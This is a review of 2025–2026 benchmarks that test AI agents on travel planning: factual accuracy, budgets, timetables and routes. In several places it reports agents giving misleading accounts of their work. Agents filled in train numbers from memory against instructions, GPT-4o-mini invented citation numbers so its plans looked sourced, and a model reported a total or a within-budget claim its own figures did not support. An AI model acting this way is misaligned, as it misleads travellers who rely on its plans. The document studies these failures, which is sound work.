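Because most travel information is not in a structured database, *VeriTrip* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) had agents plan from a frozen copy of the web, with 8,210 documents and 4,146 images covering 15 cities in China and the United States. The documents include outdated opinions, conflicting reviews and factual errors. For restaurants, agents could use structured lookup tools instead. Each of the 228 requests includes photographs of places the user wants to visit.

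The scoring program splits each plan into facts, such as a train number, departure time or hotel name, and compares them with a hidden database that people had checked against the documents. The score is the share of facts that are correct. A wrong departure time counts the same as a made-up hotel, so the score doesn't measure invention alone. It can't be compared directly with TREK's score, because in TREK one bad item fails the whole plan.

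All 11 models in the test date from 2024 or 2025. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Tool calls, simple tasks | Facts correct, simple | Tool calls, complex tasks | Facts correct, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 62.8% | 37 | 68.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 63.8% | 8 | 65.9% |
| o3 | 25 | 46.8% | 31 | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 48.2% | 11 | 51.4% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 40.2% | 19 | 49.0% |
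| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 41.8% | 14 | 44.9% |

Even the best model got nearly a third of its facts wrong. All 11 models were more accurate on the complex tasks than on the simple ones. They also searched more on the complex tasks, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the extra searching made them rely less on memory. A model may treat an easy request as one it can answer without searching.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Complex trips also contain a different mix of facts, some of which may be easier to get right. Comparisons between models give it little support, since the correlation between tool calls and accuracy on complex tasks is only about 0.2 across the 11 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about a quarter as many tool calls as o3 and got far more facts right. How a model uses the pages it finds seems to matter at least as much as how often it searches.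 Qwen3-VL-235B made 29 calls per complex task but got only 45.6% of its facts right.

False information on the web played a smaller part. When Xu and colleagues replaced misleading documents about attractions with neutral ones, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose only from 47.3% to 48.9%, so most of its errors had some other cause.

### Filling the gap after a failed search

An agent whose search finds nothing useful should search again with different words or tell the user that the information is missing. Xu and colleagues found that after a first search failed, agents often filled in the missing details from memory instead, even though their instructions required them to keep searching and not to use existing knowledge.

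This helps explain why many of the errors involved flight and train numbers and exact departure times. A model may know that fast trains run between two cities, but it is unlikely to remember which one leaves at 09:14 on a given Thursday. These details also follow a pattern, so a made-up train number looks as convincing as a real one. The flight "F1234567" in TravelPlanner was unusually easy to recognise as false.

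Sometimes an agent uses a search result that only partly matches what it needs. In one case, Qwen-VL-Max searched for a high-speed train and found a real one, but for the wrong date. It put that train in the plan instead of searching again, so every fact about the journey counted as wrong.

GPT-4o-mini also invented source numbers. Agents were supposed to cite the documents behind each attraction, and the search tool gave them the document numbers, but GPT-4o-mini labelled its sources 1, 2 and 3 instead. The itinerary would look properly referenced to a reader, even though its citations did not lead to any documents.

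The required format may have made the problem worse, because it had fields for the transport number, station, times and price of each journey but no way to mark a detail as not found. Agents in TREK could refuse the whole request, but neither test let an agent deliver a plan that openly left a detail out, as a careful human travel agent might. Xu and colleagues did not count how many errors followed a failed search, so the size of this problem is unclear.

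### Forcing a wrong clue to fit the request

An agent can also go wrong when the user's information is inconsistent. One request in VeriTrip asked for a trip to Boston and included three photographs, which showed the Museum of Fine Arts, the Boston Public Garden and the Griffith Observatory, which is in Los Angeles.

The model recognised that the third picture showed an observatory, but identified it as the Prudential Center Skywalk Observatory in Boston and did not point out that the one pictured was in a different city. Xu and colleagues argue that the word "Boston" in the request outweighed what the photograph showed. The plan looked consistent, and the user would have had no sign that their chosen place was missing.

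Here the model matched a real picture to the wrong attraction rather than inventing a place. A program that checks only whether names exist in the right city could pass such a plan, so TREK's invention rates would not capture this error.

In other cases, the agent was too vague or gave up. When shown a picture of Wudaoying Hutong, a lane in Beijing, o3 recommended visiting "hutongs" in general. Qwen-VL-Max, given a closely cropped picture of a bronze artefact in Changsha and no image search, recognised the kind of object but not its location. It repeated its reasoning until it ran out of steps and never produced a plan, a failure that a traveller would at least notice.

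Xu and colleagues also replaced the pictures with the names of the places to measure how much difficulty the pictures caused. The share of plans that met every commonsense constraint rose from 5.6% to 13.2% for GPT-4o and from 14.1% to 32.9% for Qwen-VL-Max, but the share of correct facts fell by about four percentage points for both models. They suggest that a model is more likely to answer from memory when it sees a familiar name, but has to search when it is unsure what a picture shows. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy hardly changed, so the effect may not be general.

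The Boston case shows that agents can force a clue to fit, but it is a single example, and none of these studies measured how often this happens. VeriTrip also tested older models than TREK did.

### False claims about real places

A plan that names only real places can still describe them wrongly. It might recommend a noisy hotel as quiet, or a formal restaurant as good for toddlers. Checks for invented places do not catch these errors. One possible safeguard is to make the system quote guest reviews, so that the traveller can see the evidence.

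*TRACE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 systems that recommend hotels, restaurants and attractions in conversation. The test uses 2,400 places and 34,208 reviews from Yelp, and contains 10,000 generated conversations about places in eight American cities. In the main test, the system chooses among eight candidates and should support its choice with quotations from reviews.

The researchers measured the quality of the evidence in two ways. The first score is higher when a system quotes accurately, quotes often enough and places citations near the claims they concern. For the second, a small language model checks whether the quoted review supports the claim. For example, a system would do well on the first score and badly on the second if it recommended a hotel for its quiet rooms but quoted, word for word, a guest's praise of the breakfast.

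Many systems quoted reviews accurately beside claims that the reviews didn't support. Those that copied review passages into templates, without using a language model to write the answer, scored up to 0.864 out of 1 for their quotations but only 0.110 to 0.193 for whether the reviews supported their claims. The judging model may have missed some indirect support, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap entirely. An accurate quotation is therefore weak evidence that the claim beside it is true.

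With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4-mini put the right place first 53.3% of the time, about twice as often as the best system without a language model. But it quoted reviews much less densely than the systems without a language model did. A version that searched the reviews and had to quote them gave more than twice as many quotations, but its accuracy fell to 38.1%. That version also searched differently, so the quotation rule may not be the only cause.

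The accuracy figures may also overstate GPT-5.4-mini's ability, because it generated the conversations. Two models from other developers, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-Flash, still chose correctly 48.5% and 47.7% of the time on a smaller set, and they also quoted sparingly. A fourth approach used GPT-5.4-mini to combine several reviews into a summary, and it produced almost no quotations. Zhao and colleagues found no system that was best at both choosing a place and showing the evidence for it.

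## Why do plans break budgets and other whole-trip limits?

A plan can exceed the travellers' budget even if every place in it is real and correctly described. An agent can confirm a hotel's name or a museum's closing day with one lookup, but it has to calculate the trip's total cost from the party size, the number of rooms and nights, and every fare, meal and ticket, then recalculate it whenever the plan changes. Other whole-trip limits are similar, since finding a repeated attraction or a schedule overlap requires comparing entries that may be days apart.

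### What goes into the total

Pricing a modest trip can take many multiplications, as in DeepPlanning's two-day Nanjing plan for three people. Zhang and colleagues set a pricing unit for each kind of expense.

| Expense | Price is per | Calculation (yuan) | Cost (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains | Person | (67 + 67) × 3 | 402 |
| Taxis | Vehicle | 31 + 29 + 22 + 21 + 21 + 29 + 58 | 211 |
| Hotel | Room and night | 441 × 2 rooms × 1 night | 882 |
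| Meals | Person | (99 + 294 + 53) × 3 | 1,338 |
| Tickets | Person | 30 × 3 | 90 |
| Total | | 613 (trains and taxis) + 882 + 1,338 + 90 | 2,923 |

For *n* travellers in *r* rooms for *k* nights, the rules amount to

$$
\text{Total} = n(F + M + A) + \left\lceil \frac{n}{4} \right\rceil V + r k H
$$

where *F*, *M* and *A* are one person's train fares, meals and attraction tickets, *V* is the cost of all the taxi rides for one vehicle, and *H* is the price of a room for one night. The brackets around *n*/4 mean rounding up, because a taxi takes four passengers.

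Suppose the travellers had set a limit of 2,600 yuan. An agent that counted one hotel room instead of two would calculate a total of 2,482 yuan and report that the plan was within budget, when the true cost was 323 yuan over the limit. Every price in the itinerary would still match the database. The error also grows with the length of the stay, and over six nights at the same hotel, the missing room would come to 2,646 yuan.

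The total also rises unevenly with the size of the party. If two people share each room, a fourth traveller adds 610 yuan for trains, meals and tickets. A fifth adds 1,262 yuan, because the group also needs a third room and a second taxi for every ride.

An agent that detects the overspend still has to remove it. Cutting all seven taxi rides from the Nanjing plan would save only 211 of the 323 yuan it is over budget. Either a birthday dinner at 186 yuan a head instead of 294 or a hotel at 279 yuan a room instead of 441 would save enough. But four of the plan's ten local journeys start or end at the hotel, so changing hotels means looking up four new routes, with their fares and travel times. An agent that books in the order of the trip may detect the overspend only at the end, when fixing it may require changing an early choice. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents are still poor at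 this kind of backtracking.

### High scores and failed plans

DeepPlanning has 120 travel tasks, each in a Chinese and an English version. Each task has its own sandbox, with an average of 7,708 records. Zhang and colleagues collected these records from real travel and map services for popular Chinese cities. They ran each model four times on each task and averaged the results.

The benchmark scores each plan on common sense and on the user's conditions. The common-sense score is one-eighth of a point for each of the eight headings under which the plan passes every check. The score for the user's conditions is one point if the plan meets all of them and zero otherwise. The composite score is the average of the two, and a plan counts as fully correct only if both are perfect.

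The table gives a selection from version 1.1 of the leaderboard, which Zhang and colleagues published on March 3, 2026. All the models had to search for their own information using the nine tools.

| Model and setting | Commonsense score | Plans meeting all user conditions | Whole-plan pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 86.1 | 80.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 88.5 | 83.3% | 35.0% |
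| Qwen3.5-Plus, no extended reasoning | 83.6 | 79.9% | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 79.3 | 70.9% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 78.7 | 65.9% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 67.1 | 57.7% | 5.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5, with reasoning | 47.8 | 43.7% | 0.4% |

Of GPT-5.2's plans, 83.3% met every condition in the request, but only 35.0% were entirely correct. The other 48.3% met the request but broke an unstated rule. Most of these were near misses. The commonsense score of 88.5 means that the average plan failed 0.92 of the eight commonsense headings. Between 48% and 65% of plans failed at least one, so those plans failed 1.4 to 1.9 headings each on average.

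Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.2 on both partial measures but produced far more correct plans, because its failures were concentrated in fewer plans. By the same calculation, its plans with a commonsense failure broke at least 2.9 headings each on average. Some of those runs may have failed completely, for example by ending without a usable itinerary. GPT-5.2 has the higher composite score, although a traveller would be better off with Opus 4.6.

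One mistake can fail a plan that has a near-perfect score. *HyperMCTS* (Xiao, Moudhgalya and colleagues, 2026) describes a DeepPlanning itinerary with a composite score of 93.8% that failed because it scheduled the same attraction twice. A failed plan that meets all the user's conditions cannot score higher, since missing one of the eight commonsense headings gives (7/8 + 1)/2, or 93.75%.

The commonsense heading for cost tests whether the expenses add up correctly. None of the eight headings covers a spending limit, so it appears to belong with the user's conditions. If so, GPT-5.2 exceeded the budget in no more than 16.7% of its plans, and most of its failures did not involve overspending. In 2024, by contrast, only about 8% of GPT-4-Turbo's plans met the budget in TravelPlanner when the model did its own searching.

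The ability to solve a well-defined puzzle may help little with planning a whole trip. Gemini 3 Flash solved almost all of the city puzzles in NATURAL PLAN but only 5.9% of the trips in DeepPlanning, where an agent also has to find the facts, work out which unstated rules apply and keep hundreds of details consistent.

Later results for other models remain low. In September 2026, Xiao and colleagues reported that, without the search methods their paper studies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 13.4% of DeepPlanning's trips wholly right and Qwen3.6-27B got 10.4%. Qwen3.6-27B had a composite score of 74.2. The official leaderboard was last updated in March, and developers have released stronger models since, so the best agents can probably now score above 61.5% on this test.

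Scores are lower on a newer benchmark, *LiveGeo* (2026), which appeared in November and tests agents on geographic tasks in a changing world. The best of the nine models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, got 8.7% of multi-day itineraries right. Grok 4.5 got 6.0%, and the other six got 2.0% or less. *LiveGeo* attributes the low scores to the need for all the chosen places to fit together. The benchmark has its own tasks and standard of correctness, so its scores do not mean that agents became worse after March.

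### Where Claude Opus 4.5 went wrong

Zhang and colleagues examined 80 failed travel runs by Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning switched on. They recorded 101 whole-trip failures, the most common kind, and 86 cases where the agent missed a hidden constraint. Both counts exceed 80 because one run could contain several errors.

The whole-trip category includes overlapping activities, days that do not connect, and repeated types of restaurant or attraction, as well as failures to balance competing demands under a limit. We therefore cannot tell from the count of 101 how many plans overspent.

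In the hidden-constraint cases, the agent usually had the information it needed but did not act on it, as with the flight that had too few seats for the party. It also sometimes ignored conditions the user had stated, such as a request for a three-star hotel, but Zhang and colleagues found that agents had more trouble detecting unstated conditions.

Other errors began during the search. The agent often failed to look up the distance or travel time between two places, and did so more often as the number of required attractions grew. In DeepPlanning, the same lookup also returns the fare, so skipping it can leave both the timetable and the budget incomplete. Some lookups failed because the agent used the wrong tool or entered coordinates with the wrong precision.

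Even after a successful search, the agent could misstate the result (fact displacement), and the resulting budget error grows with party size. If the agent wrote the 99-yuan lunch in Nanjing as 149 yuan, the total for three people would be 150 yuan too high. Such an error can make an affordable trip look too expensive, while understating a price can hide an overspend.

These categories describe errors at different stages, so the most common failure may not be the most common cause. A missing fare is a search error, but it can cause a whole-trip error when the agent adds up the costs. Teaching the agent to search more thoroughly might therefore prevent some of the 101 whole-trip failures without improving its ability to plan. The evidence also comes from the failed runs of one model. Opus 4.6, whose pass rate is almost three times as high, may fail in a different way.

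### Reasoning, searching and longer trips

Several developers let users switch a model's extended reasoning on or off, so researchers can measure its effect within one model. The effect was large in most cases. The figures below are whole-plan pass rates on DeepPlanning's travel tasks, from Zhang and colleagues' March 2026 leaderboard.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.4% | 35.0% |
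| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.8% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 26.3% | 25.0% |

Reasoning should help a model stay within whole-trip limits, because the model can add up the costs, find conflicts and revise earlier choices before it writes the final plan. Without reasoning, it has to write the first day's itinerary before it has worked out the last day's.

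Qwen3.5-Plus is the exception, and its small decline is probably due to chance. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), which tests much smaller models on DeepPlanning, treats a gap of less than 3.5 points between two four-run averages as too small to distinguish from chance. Qwen3.5-Plus also scored well without extended reasoning, which shows that a high score doesn't require a separate reasoning stage, though the published results don't explain how the model achieved it. Alibaba developed both the model and the benchmark.

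Models that made more tool calls generally did better. GPT-5.2 was the most notable case in the January results, with about 224 calls per trip. Even a short trip can require many calls. The two-day Nanjing plan needs ten routes between places, and the agent must also look up coordinates, opening hours, prices and the alternatives it rejects.

Zhang and colleagues also compared how models spread out their searches. GPT-5.1 bundled many calls into each turn, whereas GPT-5.2 worked step by step, took nearly ten times as many turns and performed 12.7% better. Working in sequence lets an agent use one result to decide what to look up next. But the two models differ in other ways, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from searching in sequence.

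Better results do not always come from more searching. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.5 made fewer tool calls per task (72.9, down from 79.5) and took fewer turns (12.5, down from 16.9), yet its pass rate more than tripled. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning replaced some of the trial and error.

Claude Opus 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast all had lower composite scores on seven-day itineraries than on two-day ones. On a longer trip, a model has to combine more information, and an early mistake can disrupt more of the later days.

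Part of the decline would occur even if the agents made errors at the same rate throughout. At the Nanjing plan's pace, a seven-day trip has about 35 local journeys instead of ten, so even a small error rate per journey makes at least one error more likely. DeepPlanning gives no credit for a commonsense heading if any part of it fails, so one bad journey on day six lowers the score as much as several spread across the week.

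### Keeping to a budget without knowing the prices

*TravelEval*, by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), reports the lowest recent rates of keeping plans within budget. The benchmark has 1,150 requests for trips of two to seven days between ten Chinese cities, for one to six people. In the main test, combinations of model and prompt kept between 16.8% and 38.3% of their plans within budget. Two conventional programs kept 62.73% and 92.17% of theirs within budget.

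The models had no tools. The prompt described them as having a complete database of places in the destination city, but it included only the railway stations or airports to use. They had to estimate every fare, room rate and meal price from memory, while the scoring program used the benchmark's own data. Knowing real prices would have helped only to a limited extent, because Chen and colleagues set the hotel rates partly with a table of price levels for each city. An agent in DeepPlanning, by comparison, can look up the price of every item before choosing it.

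The models' age and type also lowered the results. The seven models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5-chat, all from 2024 or 2025. The default prompt asked for a finished plan with no intermediate reasoning. GPT-5.2 did very badly on DeepPlanning without intermediate reasoning, even with tools.

Budgets were another difficulty. Chen and colleagues calculated them as

$$
\text{Budget} = (m \times \text{days} + n) \times \text{people}
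$$

where *m* is an amount per person per day and *n* is an allowance for travel between the cities. They then rounded the result. In the economy class, *m* ranges from 100 to 500 yuan and *n* is 500, so the tightest two-day budget is about 700 yuan per person for everything, including the journeys there and back. Unlike the budgets in TravelPlanner, which came from the cost of a plan that a person had written, a formula does not guarantee that a trip exists at that price. The 92.17% result shows that most of these budgets were achievable, but not that a plan could also meet the user's preferences.

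The two conventional programs follow fixed rules. Both choose highly rated attractions, group nearby ones into the same day, pick a hotel close to them and then add restaurants and transport. The first may go moderately over budget to make the trip better. The second drops the user's preferences one by one until the trip fits the budget.

The table compares the programs with four of the models using the default prompt. "Enough places" means the plan has enough beds, transport and tickets for the whole party.

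| Planner | Within budget | Enough places | Cuisine as requested | Average spent on meals (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.3% | 48.4% | 67.3% | 736 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1% | 68.6% | 79.9% | 1,342 |
| GPT-5-chat | 24.1% | 56.9% | 69.4% | 1,153 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17.9% | 64.6% | 83.5% | 1,269 |
| Flexible program | 62.7% | 100% | 90.4% | 1,427 |
| Strict program | 92.2% | 100% | 56.5% | 137 |

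The strict program's success is less impressive than it looks because it spent an average of only 137 yuan on meals for the whole party, on trips averaging nearly five days. It must have left out many meals or found almost free ones. The flexible program is a more reasonable standard because it provided for everyone, met most cuisine requests and still kept within budget about twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, it had the full price database, which the models lacked, so the gap does not measure planning ability alone.

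GPT-4o's lead among the models is doubtful for a similar reason. More than half of its plans did not provide enough capacity for the party. TravelEval scores capacity and budget separately, so a plan that is short a hotel room may pass the budget check because the total leaves out that room's cost, as in the Nanjing example.

In one of the simpler failures, Gemini 2.0 Flash was asked for a trip costing no more than 3,000 yuan and gave a total of 2,930, but its own list of expenses added up to 5,420, including 4,000 for flights. The answer format may have encouraged this kind of error, because it put the total cost and a statement that the plan was within budget before any of the expenses. A model that writes from beginning to end without reasoning first has to state the total before it has chosen what to buy.

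Asking a model to reason before answering did not always help. When asked to reason step by step about a seven-day trip with a budget of 4,200 yuan, GPT-4o left out days four to six and reported a cost of exactly 4,200 yuan. Without that instruction, it produced a complete plan for 4,130 yuan.

Chen and colleagues conclude that elaborate prompts bring little overall benefit, but in their additional runs such prompts helped more plans stay within budget. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of plans within budget from 31.1% to 46.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 24.1% to 41.3% for GPT-5-chat. DeepSeek-V3.1's share rose from 17.9% to 47.3% when it also reviewed and revised its plan. Better budgeting does not explain all of these gains, since the share of Claude's plans with enough places fell from 68.6% to 55.3%, although GPT-5-chat's rose slightly.

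### A small trial with tools

Chen and colleagues also gave just over 250 of the requests to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, which could use tools. It kept 57.0% of its plans within budget, compared with 31.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main test, and invented no attractions. The agent ran on a version 4.6 model, so some of the improvement may have come from the newer model.

The agent met the budget on 65% of easy requests, 81% of medium ones and 28% of hard ones. Hard requests combine several preferences with at least one thing to avoid, and many have a deliberately tight budget. The agent provided the right cuisine on only 18% of hard requests.

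Some of the plans within budget may not have been affordable in practice. Only 53.6% provided enough places for the party, a lower share than Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved without tools. The agent spent an average of 159 yuan per trip on hotels, compared with 1,590 for Sonnet 4.5. Even the strict program, which put saving money ahead of almost everything else, spent 475 yuan on hotels with enough beds for everyone. The agent may have made trips look cheaper than they were by leaving out rooms or nights, or by entering a nightly rate instead of the total.

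Other tests suggest that strong agents with reliable price data can usually keep to a budget. In TREK, GPT-5.6 may have overspent on only one of 533 solvable tasks. But a budget check is informative only if the scorer also confirms that the plan includes the cost of every traveller, room and night.

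## Why do the timetables fail?

A trip can stay within budget and still be impossible in the time available. Each visit may have a sensible length and start time, yet the traveller cannot get from one to the next in time. In benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, models often chose unavailable entry times, cut visits short and routed travellers back and forth across a city.

### How one visit limits the next

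When a visit ends, the next one can start only after the traveller has made the journey and cleared any queue or security check. Wang, Yang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *WorldTravel*, a benchmark from ByteDance, write this rule as

$$
s_j \ge f_i + \tau_{ij} + \delta_j
$$

where *f<sub>i</sub>* is the time the first visit ends, *τ<sub>ij</sub>* is the travel time, *δ<sub>j</sub>* is the arrival buffer and *s<sub>j</sub>* is the start of the next visit.

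Suppose a museum admits a family at 10:30 and the visit takes three hours. They leave at 13:30, travel for 20 minutes and need a 30-minute buffer at the next museum, so they can't start there before 14:20. If that museum runs tours only at 14:00, 16:00 and 17:00, they have to wait for the 16:00 tour. A two-hour tour then ends at 18:00 instead of 16:00, which pushes dinner back by two hours.

The family was 20 minutes late, but the fixed tour times turned that into a two-hour delay. If they had entered the first museum at 10:00, they would have been ready for the second by 13:50 and avoided the delay. As with an overspent budget, a planner that books in order may detect the problem only after it has booked the morning.

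### Booked days in five cities

*WorldTravel*, published in February 2026, has 150 tasks, each set in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona or Florence. Each task has 10 to 23 linked constraints. The agent can make up to 30 tool calls to look up attractions, restaurants, hotels and routes. The tools return text in one version of the test and screenshots in the other. The screenshots show web pages modelled on booking sites, where unavailable times appear in grey.

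In this benchmark, only timetable requirements are hard constraints. A plan must use an available entry slot, keep to opening hours, allow enough time for each visit and get people there early enough. Ticket prices and the choice of hotel are soft constraints, so a plan can count as workable even if it gets a price wrong.

In one task, a family of four wants to see three sights in Berlin in one day. The reference answer has them enter the DDR Museum at 10:00, the Berlin Story Bunker at 14:00 and Berlin Cathedral at 18:30. They must spend at least four hours in the bunker, so they can't leave before 18:00, and they must reach the cathedral by 18:15. That leaves 15 minutes for the journey. After two hours in the cathedral, they can't start dinner until after 20:30. The researchers made such tasks tight on purpose by blocking other entry times, often until only one itinerary worked.

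The table shows the share of tasks for which each planner produced a workable timetable.

| Planner | From text | From web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.67% | 19.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.33% | 14.00% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.67% | 2.67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.67% | 8.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.00% | 2.67% |
| People, on a sample of 30 tasks | 77.86% | |

GPT-5.2, the best model, succeeded on 49 of the 150 tasks from text and 29 from web pages. The human score comes from five people with graduate-level education, who also failed more than a fifth of the time. The tasks are demanding, but a careful person can do most of them.

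All the models date from 2025, and the best current agents would probably do better. But long timetables were still difficult in November 2026. Newer models failed more than nine times in ten on the multi-day tasks in *LiveGeo*, which include trips built around a fixed arrival and hotel check-in and check-out times.

### Why entry slots matter most

On average, GPT-5.2's text-based plans met 78% of their hard constraints, but only a third of the plans were fully workable. The next table shows how often plans met every constraint of a given kind. The averages cover the seven models tested on both versions of the benchmark.

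| Constraint | GPT-5.2, text | GPT-5.2, web pages | Average, text | Average, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available entry slot | 34% | 21% | 27% | 16% |
| Long enough visit | 50% | 41% | 42% | 30% |
| Early enough arrival | 75% | 62% | 40% | 35% |

GPT-5.2's success depended mostly on getting the entry slots right. Working from text, it got all the slots right in 51 tasks, and 49 of those plans passed every other hard check. GPT-5.1 got them all right in 53 tasks, but only 25 of its plans were workable because it more often allowed too little time for visits or arrived too late.

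In one typical failure, an exhibition offered tours at 14:00, 16:00 and 17:00, and the model scheduled the visit for the morning. In another, the user asked for an in-depth visit, which the guide page said takes four to five hours, and the model allowed two.

A planner can often fix a visit that is too short by extending it, or a late arrival by leaving the previous stop sooner. Entry slots are less flexible, since moving to another one may shift the rest of the day by an hour or more and make the next booking impossible. A sold-out slot is also a hidden constraint, like the full flights in DeepPlanning.

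The score for early arrival is high partly because there are few such constraints. The Berlin task has three and a similar task in Vienna has one, while each task has five minimum visit lengths.

The benchmark's instructions allow a visit to run past closing time if the booking page offers a late entry slot, unless the user objects. If the guide page gives a single recommended length, the visit must last exactly that long. A model that shortened a visit to end before closing could therefore fail, even though its plan would work better at a real museum.

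The scoring may also be too lenient because its three timetable functions check the entry time, the length of the visit and the early arrival, but none compares the plan's travel times with the route page. A plan with too short a time for a taxi ride might pass.

### The decline at about ten constraints

Success fell sharply as the number of hard constraints rose. On average, models working from text produced workable plans for 36.3% of tasks with six or seven hard constraints, 18.3% with eight or nine, 3.4% with ten or eleven, and 3.1% with twelve or more. GPT-5.2 stayed above 40% up to nine constraints, then dropped to 13.5% at ten or eleven.

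Compounding explains only part of this. If each constraint had failed independently at the rate implied by the smallest tasks, about 20% of plans with ten or eleven constraints would still have worked. The researchers conclude that models reach the limit of their planning capacity at about ten constraints.

The evidence for a fixed limit is mixed. The researchers also picked out the 30 tasks they considered most tightly linked, each with five fixed entry times. These should be among the larger tasks, yet GPT-5.2 solved 36.67% of them, slightly more than its 32.67% overall. The number of constraints evidently matters, but so does the way they fit together. A day with five bookings may be easier to arrange if most of the times are fixed.

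### When the model has every fact

A timetable can fail because the agent never found the opening hours, or because it found them and scheduled the visit badly. To separate these causes, the researchers reran the 30 tightly linked tasks with all the facts supplied in the prompt in a structured form: every available slot, opening period, minimum visit length, travel time and arrival buffer. They also told the models to ignore prices and hotels.

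GPT-5.2 again produced workable plans for 11 of the 30 tasks. GPT-5.1 went from four to five and Gemini 3 Pro from five to six. DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at three, and ByteDance's own Doubao-1.8-Pro fell from four to one. These scores should have risen substantially if missing facts had been the main problem, so the models mostly failed at fitting the facts together.

Qi and colleagues similarly found in TREK that agents sometimes left too little travel time even after looking up the minimum.

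The models in the test still had to infer whether the traveller wanted a brief or an in-depth visit, so some timetables may have failed because a model misread the request. With only 30 tasks, the test could also have missed a modest benefit from the extra information.

The models fail even more often when they have to read web pages from screenshots instead of text. GPT-5.2's success rate fell by 13 percentage points, and GPT-5.1's fell by more than half. Better reading of booking pages could at most bring the models back to their scores from text.

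Prices and hotel preferences mattered less for the best model, GPT-5.2. When the researchers told it to ignore them on all 150 tasks, it solved 50 from text instead of 49. Doubao-1.8-Pro improved from 13 to 27, so weaker models may make more timetable errors when they also have to handle prices and preferences.

### Routes that cross the city

Travel time depends on which places a planner schedules one after another. *TripTailor* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared model plans with highly rated itineraries from online travel agencies for 40 Chinese cities. It tested models that are now old, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini, and gave them information about the places in advance.

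Consecutive stops in these three models' plans were on average 17.1 to 18.3 km apart in a straight line, compared with 7.3 km in the real itineraries. At 30 km/h, an extra 10 km adds 20 minutes to each journey, or 80 minutes to a day with four journeys.

The comparison slightly favours the real itineraries. When a real itinerary had no restaurant, the researchers added one near the previous stop, which shortened the route. But the gap was even wider for attractions alone, with distances of 15.9 to 17.2 km compared with 5.8 km for the real itineraries.

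Shen and colleagues identify two causes. The models often failed to choose sights that were close together, and when they did, they often scheduled them at different times. A more structured procedure reduced the average distance between stops from 4.0 times that of the real plan to 1.8 times. It had GPT-4o mini rank the attractions and draft an itinerary, then added restaurants near those attractions and a central hotel.

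### Knowing the sights but not the distances

A model can describe a cathedral, a market and a palace accurately without knowing which two are within walking distance of each other. Much writing about a city describes its sights one at a time or groups them by theme. A three-day trip with four sights a day has 12 sights and 66 distances between pairs of them, and few texts would give most of those distances.

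Coordinates contain the missing information, but a model has to use them to calculate the distances between sights, then use those distances to decide which to visit on the same day.

*ItinBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models do this for trips of two to four days in Philadelphia. The models received addresses and coordinates and had to include four attractions a day. The researchers then calculated how much longer each plan's route was than the best route their algorithm found. In the third condition, the prompt also listed which attractions and hotels were near each other, and left out places that did not suit the user's preferences.

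| Model | Extra distance, no request for a short route | Asked for a short route | Asked, with nearby places grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 28.5% | 15.2% |
| Mistral Large | 27.9% | 26.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6% | 24.9% | 23.2% |
| o1 | 24.0% | 9.1% | 7.5% |

Asking for a shorter route made little difference to Mistral Large and none to Llama. GPT-4o improved somewhat, and improved much more once the prompt grouped nearby places. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models relied on verbal descriptions of the city instead of working out where things were. The grouped prompt also listed fewer candidates, which may also have helped.

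The order of visits within a day was a smaller problem than the choice of sights for that day. When GPT-4o wasn't asked for a short route, its daily routes were 12.1% longer than necessary for the places it had chosen, but its trips as a whole were 38.0% longer. Most of the extra distance came from spreading neighbouring sights over different days, which reordering the visits within each day would not have fixed.

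Not all language models share this weakness. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, cut the extra distance from 24.0% to 9.1% without the groups, presumably because it could compare locations before answering. But the share of its plans that met the benchmark's standard for user preferences fell from 18% to 4%, so it seems to have improved the route partly by giving less weight to those preferences. These models are all old by late 2026, and the results are weak evidence of how well current ones plan routes.

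Supplying distances directly can also help. *DistRAG* (Schneider and O'Sullivan, 2025) stores the distances between cities and towns and gives a model the ones relevant to each question, which lets it answer distance questions it otherwise could not. This solves the problem of missing distances, but the tests that supplied all the facts show that a model can have every travel time and still produce an unworkable day.

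### Meals and the pace of the day

A timetable can be physically possible and still make for a bad day out, with lunch at 16:00 or twenty minutes in a large museum. *TripCraft* (Chaudhuri, Purkar and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 1,000 requests for trips to American cities. It tested only GPT-4o, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest.

Each meal received a score from 0 to 1, based on how closely its time and length matched those in plans people had written. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o averaged 0.61 on seven-day trips. When the prompt described typical meal times and lengths, its average rose to 0.80.

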